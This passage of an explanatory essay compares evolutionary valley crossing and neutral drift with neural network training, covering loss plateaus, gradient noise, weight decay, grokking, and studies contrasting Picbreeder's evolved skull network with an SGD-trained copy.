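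In the two middle rows, the second mutation occurs while the first is still rare, so the intermediate never becomes common. This process is known as stochastic tunnelling. With a neutral intermediate, tunnelling requires a population well above 1/√(*μb*), which is 100,000 here. In a smaller population, the first mutation usually has to fix by drift before the second succeeds, and the overall rate is about *μ*, or one crossing in 100 million generations. The formulas also require *Nμ* to be well below one, because otherwise several successful lineages can compete.

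An intermediate can be slightly harmful and still behave as if it were neutral. Weissman and colleagues show that a fitness disadvantage below about √(*μb*) makes little difference, because the second mutation arrives before selection has removed the lineage. In the example, that threshold is 10⁻⁵, ten times the disadvantage at which selection would normally begin to outweigh drift in this population. An equally small advantage would also make little difference. The boundaries between uphill routes, plateaus and valleys are therefore less sharp than they look in a drawing of hills.

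The number of mutations that could serve as each step also matters. If there were a hundred, *μ* would be a hundred times higher, so crossing the plateau would be a thousand times faster and crossing the valley ten thousand times faster. That favours routes that work by damage, since many mutations can weaken a binding surface. The fungal ring had a further advantage, because each loss could spread separately by drift and did not depend on a beneficial pair arising.

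A third required mutation makes the wait about 32 times longer if all the intermediates are neutral and the population is well above 3 million. If each intermediate reduces fitness by 1 percent, the wait becomes a million times longer. Behe is therefore right that indirect routes become much less likely as systems become more complex when the routes require a series of harmful steps. His claim is much weaker for neutral steps, and it does not apply if each step helps.

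These calculations assume that the mutations occur in one order and never reverse. They also omit recombination, which can bring together mutations from different parents. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* finds that when an uphill route is also available, the chance of crossing a valley does not rise steadily with population size. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* reports that valley crossing can be faster if organisms with the same genes differ at random in their traits. Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that biologists know very little about which landscapes are typical in nature.

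### Why a loss plateau is not a fitness valley

The word "plateau" means different things in evolutionary biology and neural network training. Intermediate forms on a fitness plateau are no fitter than the starting form, whereas a network on a loss plateau is usually still improving, but too slowly for the change to show on an ordinary graph.

| | Effect of a small step forward | What carries the process across |
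| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss plateau | A very small improvement | A weak but consistent gradient |
| Fitness plateau | No change | Genetic drift |
| Fitness valley | A loss of fitness | Rare lineages that survive until a later mutation rescues them |

The long delay before an induction circuit forms is the kind shown in the top row, like the delay in the toy model of three multiplied parts. The circuit can form without the network first getting worse and without a lucky combination of changes.

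On an exactly flat stretch of the landscape, plain gradient descent stops because the gradient is zero, whereas mutation and drift keep changing a population. With small enough steps, gradient descent also cannot cross a region of higher loss, because every step lowers the loss. Real training uses larger steps and random samples of data, so the loss can rise for a time and the network may cross such a region if the rise is small.

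Whether a route contains a valley depends on which steps are possible. In the earlier example of two weights that had to match, a mutation that raised only one weight by 0.1 would enter a valley. Gradient descent avoids it because it changes both weights in the same step, so the loss falls along the whole route. Evolution could avoid the valley only if both mutations occurred in the same birth, which is the slowest route in the table of waiting times.

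### One network instead of a population

Training tolerates failure better than evolution does, because even a network that performs poorly gets its next update. Engineers do abandon unpromising runs, however, which is a form of selection between networks.

During stochastic tunnelling, a population is protected because only a small minority carries the harmful mutation, while the rest keep the working version. If every carrier dies, the population loses almost nothing, and the mutation can arise again. A single network has no unaffected majority, so a damaging update makes the whole network worse until later updates repair the damage or engineers restore a saved checkpoint.

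Networks also begin with spare parts, such as the extra attention heads in Singh and colleagues' small transformer. Organisms have spare copies of genes too, but each copy has to arise by mutation and then persist without decaying. A transformer is therefore less likely to become dependent on a particular head, even when it depends on the function that head performs.

This may explain why the parts are easier to replace. Early and late induction circuits in two large models shared only about a third of their combined heads, although the function persisted. The fungal ring has kept its third protein for about 800 million years. The comparison is uneven, because many similar heads can take over from one another, while a protein in the ring has to fit particular neighbours. In a network, a method such as matching on the previous token may be entrenched, rather than the component that carries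 it out.

### Does training have anything like neutral drift?

Constructive neutral evolution needs changes that spread without improving anything. In neural network training, noise from sampling the data may be a source of such changes, though this noise differs from mutation.

Mutation alters a useless gene as readily as a useful one, but gradient noise changes only weights that affect the output. For example, in the toy model of three multiplied numbers, no training sample can change *a* while *b* and *c* are zero.

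Noise can move weights that do affect the output, even where many settings work equally well. Suppose a network outputs *a* × *b* and the correct output averages 1. The pair *a* = 2 and *b* = ½ is as good as *a* = *b* = 1, so the network could in principle wander between them at no cost. Let *g* be the error on one noisy sample and η the learning rate. One step changes *a* to *a* − η*gb* and *b* to *b* − η*ga*, and a little algebra gives

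new (*a*² − *b*²) = (1 − η²*g*²) × old (*a*² − *b*²)

If η*g* is 0.1, the difference between the squared weights shrinks by 1 percent in one step. As long as the steps are small, it shrinks whether the error is positive or negative, so the noise pushes the network towards equal weights. Genetic drift has no preferred direction.

Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A component that does nothing useful fades, much as an unused gene decays, except that its weights always shrink towards zero. Weight decay can also create dependence between parts. Suppose two heads add their outputs to reach a total of 1. The sum of their squared weights, which weight decay penalises, is 1 if one head produces the whole output and ½ if each produces half. Training then favours sharing, and removing either head halves the output. This dependence is not neutral,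 because sharing lowers the penalty.

Performance can stay constant while a network changes a great deal. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on division in a number system that wraps around after 96. It learned at least 99 percent of the training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on new examples stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99 percent at about step 79,000. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

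Regular patterns formed gradually in the activations and attention weights throughout the long interval. These changes had a direction, because the run used weight decay and the loss can keep falling after accuracy has reached its maximum. Judged by accuracy alone, they look like neutral change.

Singh and colleagues' two-strategy transformer is the closest candidate for constructive neutral evolution in a neural network. It came to rely on its first layer, although a one-layer network learned the same late strategy just as well. Nobody has shown that this dependence arose through neutral changes. Researchers could test for the process by duplicating a head in a trained network, halving each copy's output so that performance stays the same, and continuing training. If each copy lost a different ability and the network then needed both, the result would resemble the fungal ring. They would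 still have to rule out an advantage from sharing the work between the copies.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Most comparisons between evolution and training involve different tasks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same picture, one evolved and one trained by gradient descent.

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents for the next generation. A small neural network drew each image by converting each pixel's coordinates into a colour. Mutation could change the network's weights and also add neurons and connections. Researchers can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture to see how the network builds its output.

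One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it to an equivalent network with standard layers, then used SGD to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to copy the picture. The second network's skull looked effectively identical to the original.

The evolved network represented the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and kept using it. The trained network showed this symmetry only in the final picture, not in any of its 12 underlying layers. When the researchers varied single weights, the evolved network's skull opened its mouth or winked one eye, while the trained network's image became distorted. They chose examples that showed both networks at their best, and published the full set.

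Kumar and colleagues call the evolved organisation a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the other organisation a fractured entangled representation, in which the network encodes the same regularity in several places and mixes unrelated features.

The paper attributes the difference largely to the order of learning. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before there was a skull, and later features built on it. SGD trained the network on the whole picture from the beginning. If this explanation is right, entrenchment can be useful, because a regularity that later parts depend on remains available to all of them. Adjusting everything at once would then help a network assemble interlocking parts, but make it less likely to reuse one part in many places.

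However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of evolution, because people chose the parents and people tend to like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images without people choosing the parents. It produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that having a fixed target matters more than whether changes come from mutation or a gradient.

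The target also favoured the evolved network, because the skull was that network's own output and a compact way of drawing it was therefore certain to exist. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, raise a related concern about relying on pictures from a human-curated process, and their experiments suggest that the wiring is another cause. When they kept the evolved network's sparse connections and retrained the other weights by gradient descent, some symmetrical features returned. Another network developed clearer features after they removed duplicate neurons, which reduced it from 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard pruning methods did not produce clearer features at the same size.

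Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of weights they could disturb while an AI model still recognised the picture. This measure is imperfect because it also counts weights that do nothing. Their results still show that gradient descent can find partly organised solutions when the architecture suits the picture, although it did not recover the original evolved solution.

Changing the loss can also make a network more regular, so open-ended evolution is probably not the only way to get one. Sheppard and colleagues trained an additional network to compress the main network's activations and penalised the main network for patterns that were hard to compress. When the main network learned to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, its internal patterns were visibly more regular than those from ordinary training. In the division task, the same method reduced the number of steps before grokking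 by a median factor of about 12 compared with weight decay alone. The saving in computation is smaller because each step also had to update the additional network.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that the internal difference matters when training continues, even if the outputs start out identical. They repeatedly trained networks on part of the input, first towards a variation of the original pattern and then back, and measured how much the output on the rest of the input got worse. The evolved networks forgot substantially less than conventionally trained ones.

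Lehman and Stanley showed why with a simpler test. They built a network by hand to compute the absolute value of a number, with one weight controlling the slope on both sides of zero, so training on positive numbers alone can also change the slope for negative numbers. The benefit was limited to variations that fitted the network's organisation, and too large a change in slope could still break it. Lehman and Stanley also co-authored the skull study and the study by Sheppard and colleagues, so these findings are not independent.

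The evidence about language models is more limited. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. This is consistent with GPT-3 having separate, overlapping methods for the same sum. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, which could mean that its methods had become unified or only that it had learned more cases.

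*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) suggests the opposite. It describes how a network can track several independent parts of a situation in separate directions of its activations. Three parts that need four dimensions each would take 64 dimensions if the network represented every combination jointly, but only nine if it stored them separately. However, factored activations do not show whether changing a single weight would alter one feature and leave the others intact, which is how the two skull networks differed.
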